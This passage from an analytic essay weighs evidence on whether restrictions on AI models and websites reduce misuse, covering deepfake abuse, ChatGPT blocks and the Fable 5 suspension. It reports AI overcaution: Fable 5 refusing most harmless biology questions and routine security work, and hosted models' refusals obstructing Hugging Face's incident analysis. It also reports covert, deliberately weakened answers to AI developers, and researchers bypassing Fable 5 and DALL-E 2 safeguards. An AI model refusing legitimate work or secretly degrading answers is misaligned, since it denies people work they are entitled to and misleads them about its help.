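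Anh Vu, Thomas and colleagues studied a much larger operation in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). In December 2022 police forces in several countries seized 48 booter domains, the web addresses customers used. Over half of the seized services came back, typically within one day. In May 2023 police seized 13 more domains, most belonging to services that had returned after the first round. All of those services came back, typically within two days.

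The reopened sites got 80–90% fewer visitors, even though they looked almost the same. Customers had lost the address, and some probably feared that the new site was a police trap, since police were running fake booters. The first round cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but attack numbers returned to normal within about six weeks, and the second round had almost no visible effect. The seized services had not recovered their visitors, so most of the attacks must have come from other booters. Nobody tracked individual customers, so the same people may have moved or new ones may have replaced them.

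A 30% fall that lasts six weeks prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks. That may justify an occasional police operation, especially since some operators left the business for good. It is a poor result for a permanent restriction, and the second round suggests that repeated seizures can become less effective as operators learn to keep spare domains ready.

### Age checks and the sites that ignore them

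American age-verification laws are the most direct test of the claim that restrictions burden those who obey. In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) reports that 25 states had such laws in force by January 2026. Sixteen of them specifically accept a government identity document as proof. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025 by six votes to three, ruling that it burdened adults' speech only incidentally.

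David Lang and colleagues measured the response in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025). They used Google search data and compared states that had a law with synthetic controls. They had registered the plan in advance, and they repeated the analysis with many reasonable variations to make sure that the result did not hang on one choice. In the three months after a law took effect:

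- searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51%
- searches for XVideos, the largest site that did not comply, rose by 48%
- searches for VPNs rose by 24%

In most of these states, Pornhub had complied by blocking all visitors instead of checking their ages, so the 51% drop in searches for it is partly due to the site's withdrawal. The two percentages also have different bases, so they can't be subtracted. If Pornhub had 100 searches for every 60 for XVideos before the law, it lost 51 and XVideos gained 29, which offsets 57% of the loss. If the two sites had started with equal searches, the offset would be 94%. Neither figure includes people who moved to smaller sites or used a VPN to return to Pornhub.

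The study cannot show whether the laws protect children, because search data don't reveal a user's age. A 12-year-old who comes across pornography by accident may be less likely to use a VPN than an adult who doesn't want to upload a driving licence. If so, the laws could work better for children than for users overall. But most of the measured movement probably came from adults doing something lawful, and a company that ignored the law benefited from it. A site that checks ages loses visitors to one that doesn't, so each site has less reason to comply while its rivals go unpunished.

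The pattern resembles what happened when British providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, and users switched to close substitutes that were still easy to reach. British law on age checks tries to avoid this by covering every service that people in the country can reach, wherever its owner is. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law also rejects a simple "I am over 18" button and demands "highly effective" checks. Wider coverage should leave fewer non-complying sites to switch to, provided that the regulator can reach foreign ones, but it does not by itself stop people from using VPNs to avoid the checks.

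### When a surviving copy goes unused

Tony Peng objects that misusers abroad could still download a banned model, but the formula's e includes only those who actually do, and they may be far fewer. The Liberator's plans were free for years while buyers paid for kits, and pirated e-books stayed online while readers bought legal ones. How far use falls depends mostly on how much less convenient the remaining copies are, how many outlets a restriction leaves open, and how quickly new outlets replace the closed ones. Blocking 53 piracy sites did well on all three counts, but new booters replaced the seized ones too quickly, and the age-verification laws left too many outlets open.

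Weights are harder to restrict than most of these goods. Drug users, film pirates and booter customers have to keep coming back, and each return is another chance to stop them, whereas someone who downloads a model needs to succeed only once. Suppose half of all misusers already have a copy when a restriction begins, and it stops 80% of the others. Then e is 0.6, even though the restriction worked very well on those it could still affect. This favours acting early, or acting on something misusers need repeatedly, such as rented computing power for the largest models or a website that runs the model for them. Makers of sexual deepfakes have relied heavily on such websites.

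A low e may not last, either. Printed guns were rare when printers were expensive and the designs were bad, and they became more common as both improved, even though the same people could download the plans all along. An open model that few criminals use today could likewise become popular once someone packages it in an app. And a determined misuser will spend an afternoon looking for a file if necessary.

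## Did restrictions on models and websites reduce deepfake abuse?

Sexual deepfakes are fake sexual images or videos of real people, made without their consent. They provide the best direct evidence on the misuse of open AI models, because models that can make them have been public since 2022 and many of the people who misuse these models do so on public websites. Companies and governments have tried to restrict the models, the sites that share them and the sites that publish the images. In a few cases, researchers measured what happened afterward.

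### From a downloadable model to a website

The hosted model, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, came first, in April 2022. OpenAI kept this image generator on its own servers, filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrities' names, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards. But in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) say they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual deepfakes of particular people on a large scale.

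In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0. Its training data included pornography, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch off its safety filter. Within months, other people had built tools that taught the model a particular person's face from a few photographs. Websites and apps that required no technical skill followed. The research firm Graphika, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. The two models differed in training data as well as openness, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights.

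Kamachee and colleagues found the same pattern in video. In October 2025 they searched several websites for the ten most popular families of open video models. Two families, Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, made up 86% of the results on sexual Reddit forums, compared with 40% on ordinary AI forums. On Civitai, the main site for sharing altered image and video models, Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos but also 91% of the other videos, so its dominance there mostly reflects its general popularity. These shares leave out hosted models and less popular open ones. They also cover all sexual content, including videos of invented people, because the researchers could not count abusive content separately.

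### A safer model that few people wanted

Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues later counted the altered versions on Civitai that carried a sexual tag, and found 37,075 for Stable Diffusion 1.x and 186 for 2.x. Stability AI appears to have resumed training on sexual images for its next model, SDXL, released in July 2023. SDXL had 19,015 such versions.

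The filter directly explains only part of the large gap between 1.x and 2.x. There were 49 sexual versions of 1.x for every 100 non-sexual ones, compared with 20 for 2.x. That implies about 75,700 non-sexual versions of 1.x and only about 930 of 2.x, so people mostly avoided 2.x for non-sexual purposes too. With the same number of non-sexual versions but 1.x's ratio, 2.x would have had about 456 sexual versions instead of 186. The filter may also have caused some of 2.x's unpopularity. Users complained that the new model was poor at celebrities and artists as well as nudity, and one wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not make sexual images.

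Stability AI had therefore made a safer model but had not necessarily reduced abuse, because version 1.x stayed available. Anyone who found 2.x useless for making deepfakes could carry on with the older model, so for those users s·h in the formula was probably close to 1. Abuse kept growing in the following years. Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, although they cover other kinds of child exploitation as well as fake images. If Stability AI had filtered the first version instead of the second, users would have had no equally good open model to go back to, at least for a while.

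Filtering also has to be thorough. Alibaba reported in one sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from Wan's training data, but Wan still became a leading model for sexual video. Alibaba did not answer the researchers' questions about how it had filtered the data.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Many of the uploads on Civitai are adapters, small files that adjust a model to produce a particular style, pose or face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found 33,804 adapters there in January 2025 that were flagged as depicting real people, about 15% of all adapters on the site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used a different label and counted 34,439, which people had downloaded almost 15 million times. Of about 2,000 deepfake models examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and some depicted people who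 were not public figures in any ordinary sense.

Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people on its own pages, but it could not control what users made with adapters they downloaded. In August 2024 it also banned paid requests for depictions of real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that such requests continued, so the ban was largely ineffective at first.

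In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned all models designed to recreate real people. The news site 404 Media called this a "major blow" to people who make deepfakes. Users then organised to save the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media reported that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

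Dividing 5,000 by the 33,804 adapters counted in January suggests that about 15% of the banned files reappeared. That would be a large reduction in what people could easily find, but the ratio is only a rough guide:

- The total had probably grown by May. Users added almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone, and at that rate there would have been about 43,000 by the time of the ban, which lowers the share to 12%.
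- The 5,000 are only the copies that came to light on Hugging Face. Others may be on archive sites, in private groups or on users' own computers.
- Many of the files depict the same people. Wagner and Cetinic could confidently identify 8,243 different people, so 5,000 well-chosen files could cover a large share of the victims.
- Users presumably saved the popular files first, in which case the missing 85% accounted for much less than 85% of the use.

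Some of the 5,000 may also have been on Hugging Face already. Hawkins and colleagues found only about 200 deepfake models there in December 2024, but they searched for only two model families and skipped files that few people downloaded.

The ban also removed the largest public outlet for new adapters, a benefit that the ratio leaves out. A determined user can still make an adapter from about 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes, so the ban mainly affects people who would use a ready-made file but wouldn't make their own. Nobody has counted how many of those people gave up. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for coded terms often associated with this kind of abuse and found more than 29,000 models. That figure can't show whether the ban worked, because the terms also have innocent uses and there is no comparable count from before the ban.

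### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was partly a product of displacement. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, and became the most prominent marketplace for sexual deepfakes. The site had rules about whom users could target, but *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found little enforcement of them.

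On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week after the vote, the website MrDeepfakes closed, stating that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. It is not known whether the Act led the provider to do this.

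*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) treated the two events as one shock and looked for its effect on three other forums. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board; the paper leaves the other two unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. The researchers collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025. For each section where people shared or requested deepfakes, they built a synthetic control from the same site's other pornographic sections, which the Act should have affected much less. If the law and the closure had deterred people, activity in the deepfake sections should have fallen below the control's.

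The table shows the average weekly difference from the synthetic control over the 23 weeks after the House vote. The last column gives the result of the usual test of whether the difference could be due to chance.

| Forum and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference | Larger than in every unaffected section? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | Yes |
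| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | Yes |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | Yes |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | Yes |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | No |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | No |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarise these results as activity at or above the expected level on every site. Six of the seven series fit that description, though the small rise in posts tagged as fakes on Website B could easily be chance. The exception is posts about celebrities on Website B, which fell, but that drop could also be chance, or users may have stopped using the "celebrities" tag. The 4chan result is weaker than the others because an outage took the site down for eleven days in April, ending only three days before the vote, and because a test comparing just ten sections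 could not have reached the usual standard of significance.

These numbers show no sign of deterrence. It is less clear whether they show displacement, because the increase seems too large to be displacement alone. According to the study, MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors in all and 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, and its additional new contributors add up to more than 2,500 over the 23 weeks, although some people may be counted more than once because anyone who returned after two months away counted as new. Even if everyone who posted on MrDeepfakes had moved to Website A, they would probably not account for the whole rise there. Some of it could have come from people who had only watched before, but much of it was probably growth that would have happened anyway.

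The comparison sections cannot show whether the law caused the increase. AI tools were making deepfakes easier to produce, while most other kinds of pornography had no similar boost. A synthetic control built from those other kinds would miss this growth, so the estimate would count it as an effect of the law. The timing on Website A fits this explanation, since activity there began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users were anticipating the Act or reacting to a British deadline for websites to assess illegal content. The result barely changed when they moved the starting date of the analysis back to that deadline, which shows that the increase is real but does not identify its cause.

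The study also can't show whether total abuse rose or fell. It covers three forums and leaves out private chats, other websites and the activity that ended with MrDeepfakes. And it tested the announcement of a law more than its enforcement. The platforms' duty to remove images did not begin until May 2026, and the researchers saw no sign of removals on any of the three forums.

### Enforcement since May 2026

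Since 19 May 2026 platforms have had to let victims request removal, and to take down the images and known identical copies within 48 hours, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, had already written to more than a dozen large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). On 20 May it warned 12 "nudify" websites, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. These websites risk penalties of up to $53,088 per offence, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

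The duty applies to published images, so a nudify site could presumably comply by adding a working removal process and keep selling its service. Some states go further. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards, and Minnesota has banned nudification technology itself. The AI company xAI sued in July to block the Minnesota law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but considers the law far too broad.

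In June 2026 US authorities seized web domains under the federal Act for the first time. They took over two addresses used by CFake, a site with about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* reports. The site had 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month. French police also arrested a man in Nice whom they accuse of helping to run it. Seizing a domain often achieves little on its own, and many attack-for-hire services quickly returned after losing theirs. An arrest may make a return less likely, but users can still move to another site.

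No study seems to have measured abuse since the duty began. In September the FTC was still asking the public to report platforms that miss the 48-hour limit, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). A count of these reports would be hard to interpret because it could rise as more victims learn they can complain.

Among the forums in the study, removal duties would probably have the least effect on Website A and 4chan. Website A has no removal process, and its domain and hosting records point to Belize. 4chan accepts requests, but its posts usually disappear within days, often before a request could take effect. Website B seems to honour requests and lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it won't host. A removal rule will probably have the most effect on large platforms that want to stay within the law, where a fake image is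 also most likely to reach the victim's friends and colleagues.

### When Grok made it easy

In the winter of 2025–26, by contrast, a mainstream product made this abuse easier. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is a hosted model also built into the social network X. From late December, users widely misused its image-editing feature to undress or sexualise women in photographs. At the peak, on 8 January 2026, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour (cited by Kamachee and colleagues).

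At that rate Grok would have produced as many images as CFake's whole collection in less than 39 hours. The comparison is loose, because "sexualised" includes pictures of people in swimwear and the peak may not have lasted for days. But the volume is still remarkable given that free open models had been able to do the same thing for more than three years. Many of the people who used Grok this way were probably casual misusers who had never installed an open model or looked for a nudify site. They were already on X, could use the feature with a short request, and could see other people using it.

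The episode also weakens the assumption that hosted models are the safe alternative. A hosted model prevents abuse only if its owner chooses to refuse abusive requests. In November 2025, before this episode, Kamachee and colleagues found that Grok's video tool, which xAI had deliberately allowed to make sexual content, accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in their Reddit sample. A rule that removed open models but not products like this would leave misusers an easy substitute.

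Unlike the developer of an open model, xAI could change Grok for every user at once. NBC News reported that X limited some of the images after a public backlash, but that Grok would still make them. Data from a single peak hour can't show how much abuse those limits prevented. Measuring that would require counts made the same way before and after the limits, as well as figures for nudify sites, since some people Grok refused may have gone there instead.

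### Is the cat out of the bag?

Kamachee and colleagues dispute what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on one developer's models are pointless when other companies have already released models without them. They argue that small obstacles stop many people, especially as a substantial share of the perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. Their main evidence comes from piracy, where making illegal copies harder to find increased legal sales. They also argue that safeguards can prevent people from making explicit images by accident, keep abusive tools out of the mainstream and make it easier for the law to target anyone who deliberately removes the protections.

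The third reply is that early choices have lasting effects. The collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion appeared in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse images in it in December 2023, and its makers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. This is a good reason to add safeguards before the first release. But it also partly supports the argument this reply is meant to answer, because a later correction does little about copies already in use.

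The evidence from Grok and from requests on 4chan supports the first reply better than the evidence from piracy does, because it concerns the same abuse. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section and found that 86% asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates. These people were asking strangers for images that free software could already produce, so the effort or skill involved was still an obstacle for them in 2025.

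But the strangers often did the work for free. On Civitai, where users could pay for such work, explicit requests of any kind paid about $6 on average, according to Ghosh and colleagues. An obstacle that stops 99 people out of 100 achieves much less if the hundredth will do the work for the others. Safeguards on a model therefore work best alongside pressure on the forums and websites where people without the skill find someone, or an app, to do it for them.

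The argument that restrictions come too late once a model has been released is weakest when AI gains a new ability. Stable Diffusion 1.x was an image model, so developers who released video models three years later could still have affected how easy it was to make abusive videos. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported that the number of realistic AI videos of child abuse it discovered rose by 26,362% between 2024 and 2025. The percentage is so large because it had found very few in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten of the 2025 video models, and the developers of eight had reported no filtering of sexual material from their training data.

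## What do AI restrictions cost people who obey them?

Hardly anyone has a lawful use for a nudify app, so we can learn little from the deepfake cases about how restrictions burden people who obey them. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and coding assistants for ordinary work, and several times since 2023 a government or company has suddenly cut some of them off.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

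Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. It lifted the block four weeks later. The block was meant to protect privacy rather than prevent misuse, but it let economists compare programmers in Italy, who lost access overnight, with those in nearby countries, who kept it.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) made the first comparison that same month, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a new version of their software. After that the gap disappeared. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only about 2.4% of these programmers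 released anything on a given day, and the margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 10% to one of 90%. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, nor did the results for programmers who listed no organisation.

The two economists later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and found no overall effect on experienced programmers, though they did slightly fewer routine tasks such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days without ChatGPT. This may be because ChatGPT often got programming questions wrong at the time and beginners were slow to notice.

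Both papers cover only the first days of the block. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the whole block and the four weeks after it. It estimates that losing ChatGPT cut Italian developers' coding output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, developers reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more. ChatGPT raised beginners' output the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

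The longer window suits work that takes weeks, so I would trust this study more for the direction of the effect than for its size. The 6.4% is an average over all developers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them used it and the others lost nothing, the users' output must have fallen by 19%, which is a lot for a tool that was five months old, especially when GitHub's own coding assistant, Copilot, still worked. All three studies cover only public activity on GitHub, and the output measure behind the 6.4% counts the number of contributions, not their quality. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured quality in their second paper by the share of proposed changes that project owners accepted, and found that this share rose among less experienced programmers.

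After the block, Italians' use of Tor, software that hides a user's location, rose, and so did Google searches for VPNs, as they had after American age-verification laws. Kreitmeir and Raschky call this evidence of evasion tentative in their later paper. If it is right, evasion reduced both the burden of the block and its effect, because a restriction that lawful users can get around in ten minutes doesn't burden them much but is also unlikely to stop many misusers.

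### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Early users needed a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country to open an account. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, studied whether scientists in the excluded countries used ChatGPT anyway.

The researchers had no usage records, so they built a detector. They took abstracts of preprints (papers posted before journal review) from before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained software to tell the originals from the polished versions. ChatGPT overused some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and avoided others, and patterns like these help identify polished text. On abstracts whose origin the researchers knew, their detector outperformed two commercial ones.

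By August 2023 it flagged about 12.6% of new preprints. Use was 7.7% higher in countries with restrictions, apparently meaning percentage points. In China the share was about 22%, compared with 11% in countries with legal access. There was no significant gap in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, but one appeared later. Over the whole period, after adjusting for subject and month, the gap was 7.9 points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points in a sample from computing, physics, mathematics and related fields. It appeared before any major Chinese chatbot was open to the public, so legal substitutes probably don't explain it.

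The detector wrongly flagged 2–4% of abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, though this error rate was no higher for the restricted countries. A more serious limit is that it detects only help with writing. It would miss a biologist in Boston who has ChatGPT write her code but needs no help with English, yet it would count a colleague in Shanghai who uses ChatGPT only to fix his English.

Chinese scientists may also have wanted ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere did. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about 2 points higher where ChatGPT was restricted. But over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so this is mostly a comparison between China and a few of its neighbours. It shows that a great deal of use continued despite the restriction, but it doesn't rule out that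 some scientists gave up, so the paper's conclusion that the restriction was "ineffective" is somewhat too strong.

Both blocks were early and weakly enforced. Italy's lasted four weeks. Until OpenAI tightened its block on traffic from China in July 2024, resellers openly offered accounts, phone numbers and relay servers. A provider that demanded identity documents would stop more people, but it would also burden lawful users more than these blocks did.

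### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government imposed a much stricter restriction in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing security flaws. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees.

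Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the order did not cover them. Anthropic's older models stayed available. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and that model returned the next day.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Chinese model from the maker of Kimi K3. If so, the bypass added almost no risk, and the public got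 almost nothing in return for what it lost in the suspension. But Anthropic chose the tests and had a strong interest in this result. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have only Anthropic's side.

Some burdens on users outlasted the suspension. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding requests. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos than American ones. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries had used an earlier Mythos model for defence, but in September its latest successor was still open only to a set of US organisations. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that buy AI services that they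 might need to check their users' nationality.

### Did the ban push users to Chinese models?

Many commentators thought the suspension had caused customers to switch to Chinese companies. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* tested this with daily traffic on the model platform OpenRouter. The table gives each group's share of the text that developers sent to models. The third row is the combined share of DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent, which the post lists separately.

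| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| GLM (Z.ai, China) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

The post concludes that GLM took Anthropic's share. Anthropic fell from 20.7% to 17.6% while GLM went from nothing to 6.7%, but Z.ai released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in the same few days. It cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, and a good model at that price would have drawn developers in any month.

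GLM's daily traffic fits a product launch better than it fits developers leaving Anthropic because Fable 5 was unavailable. Fable 5 went offline on the evening of Friday 12 June, and GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter on Tuesday 16 June. In the three days between, GLM's traffic fell from about 63 billion tokens (small pieces of text) a day to between 36 and 50 billion. On the Tuesday it jumped to 262 billion. However, two of those three days were a weekend, when traffic probably dips anyway, and some developers may have needed longer to switch.

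These figures also show that an older version of GLM, GLM-5.1, already carried nearly 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in early June. The weekly table seems to leave it out.

Chinese models as a group did not gain share either. They already dominated OpenRouter before the ban, and GLM and the other four companies had a combined share of 66.8% in the first week and 65.8% in the last. GLM seems to have taken most of its new traffic from its Chinese rivals. Anthropic's share peaked at 20.7% in the week it launched Fable 5. Measured from the week before the launch, its share fell by only 1.5 points, and because the whole market was growing, it handled about a fifth more text at the end of June than at the start.

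Anthropic may have lost some business on OpenRouter because of the suspension, but the data don't show how much. The popular version of the story is mostly wrong, though it could still prove right in the long run. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model that nobody could withdraw, and a company choosing a supplier may remember that. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which made American models in general look less dependable.

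All this concerns lawful users, mostly developers choosing a tool for their work, so their switching is not displaced harm and does not show what a criminal would have done. It does affect how much lawful users lose, because a good substitute softens a restriction for them just as it does for misusers. Developers who could do the job with GLM-5.2 or an older Anthropic model lost little in those weeks, while anyone with a task that only Fable 5 could do had to wait.

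### Refusals of lawful work

Providers of hosted models can also restrict individual requests. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately set them to catch many requests that are probably harmless. Lawful users are affected so often because dangerous requests are rare. If one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 100 harmless questions for every dangerous one.

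Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch, according to an Anthropic figure reported in Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News*. That average is a poor guide for biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company released the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A small pseudonymous test on the site seconds0.pages.dev found that Fable 5 blocked between 53% and 100% of harmless exam questions in school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, and that it blocked school biology questions more often than virology questions.

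An update in August cut the biology interventions by about 85%, mainly for health questions and teaching. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The scientists get a weaker model instead of nothing, so they lose the difference between that model and Fable 5. Anthropic also charges them for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, which it says is meant to disrupt organised attacks on the safeguards.

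Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 openly redirected questions about biology or hacking, but at first gave deliberately weakened help on certain requests from AI developers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model, the question or the restriction was the cause.

Security work has become easier since then. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for software flaws, and its security filters interrupt programmers about 60% less often, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. It still redirects requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points), writing code that exploits a flaw, and scanning programs without their source code. Both defenders and attackers routinely do all three.

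Nobody has counted the experiments or repairs that AI refusals have delayed, just as nobody has properly measured what pain patients lost when OxyContin was reformulated. Anthropic publishes how often its filters are triggered, but that doesn't measure what users lost as a result.

### Did the attacker have better tools than the victim?

The strongest evidence that safeguards hurt the wrong people is the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm that also does security work, says Hugging Face had less access to capable tools than its attacker. It argues that such safeguards "constrain the compliant and inconvenience nobody else."

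Statements from both sides support the first part. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that hosted models' safeguards blocked its analysis of the attack and that it turned to GLM-5.2 instead. At that point Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it or with which model. Five days later OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attack came from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with their refusals reduced and its usual filters switched off. Hugging Face was therefore analyzing an attack by largely unrestricted frontier models with a model some way behind them.

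But the gap did limited damage, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion with help from its own AI system. The refusals only hindered the later investigation, which GLM-5.2 did quickly. Running the model on its own machines also meant that no stolen passwords or attack data left the company, a reason to prefer an open model even if the hosted ones had answered. Hugging Face does not name the models that refused or say how much time it lost, and it says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

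Mishcon de Reya's broader conclusion doesn't follow from this case. The developer had removed the safeguards itself for a test, so no criminal got round them, and the incident provides no information about people whom the safeguards turned away at other times. It does show that restrictions hindered defenders. A ban on Chinese open models might also have taken away the tool that Hugging Face fell back on.

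### Vetting the people who need more

The usual remedy is to let vetted people use a less restricted model. Mishcon de Reya recommends this, with "real accountability attached". Much as with a gun permit, people have to apply, and the supplier keeps a record of who has access.

OpenAI's programme is the larger one, judging by published figures. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using the company's security models. One tier of access covers common defensive work, and another, which is harder to enter, covers more sensitive tasks. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities, local governments and community banks.

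Two thousand is a respectable start but a small part of the need. The MS-ISAC, which shares warnings among American state and local governments, alone serves thousands of public organisations. Anthropic has separate programmes for security and the life sciences but has not said how many people are in either. In August, it had only just enrolled the first participants in the life sciences programme.

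Vetting helps only those who apply before they need it. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the break-in, although such a central site was an obvious candidate. A small firm that has never thought about AI and security will be in a worse position when it is attacked. Vetting also suits established institutions better than freelance researchers, students or people in countries the US government distrusts. And it gives attackers a reason to steal approved accounts, which have access to the less restricted model.

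For now, open-weight models fill many of these gaps. Mishcon de Reya says that running them locally is the only reliable way to do some authorised security testing, and lawyers use them for confidential documents that may not leave the building. Restricting open models would therefore burden these users heavily if hosted models kept refusing legitimate work, and much less if providers vetted most of these users and gave them access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many applicants it turns down or how long the others wait.

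## Do serious attackers depend on open models?

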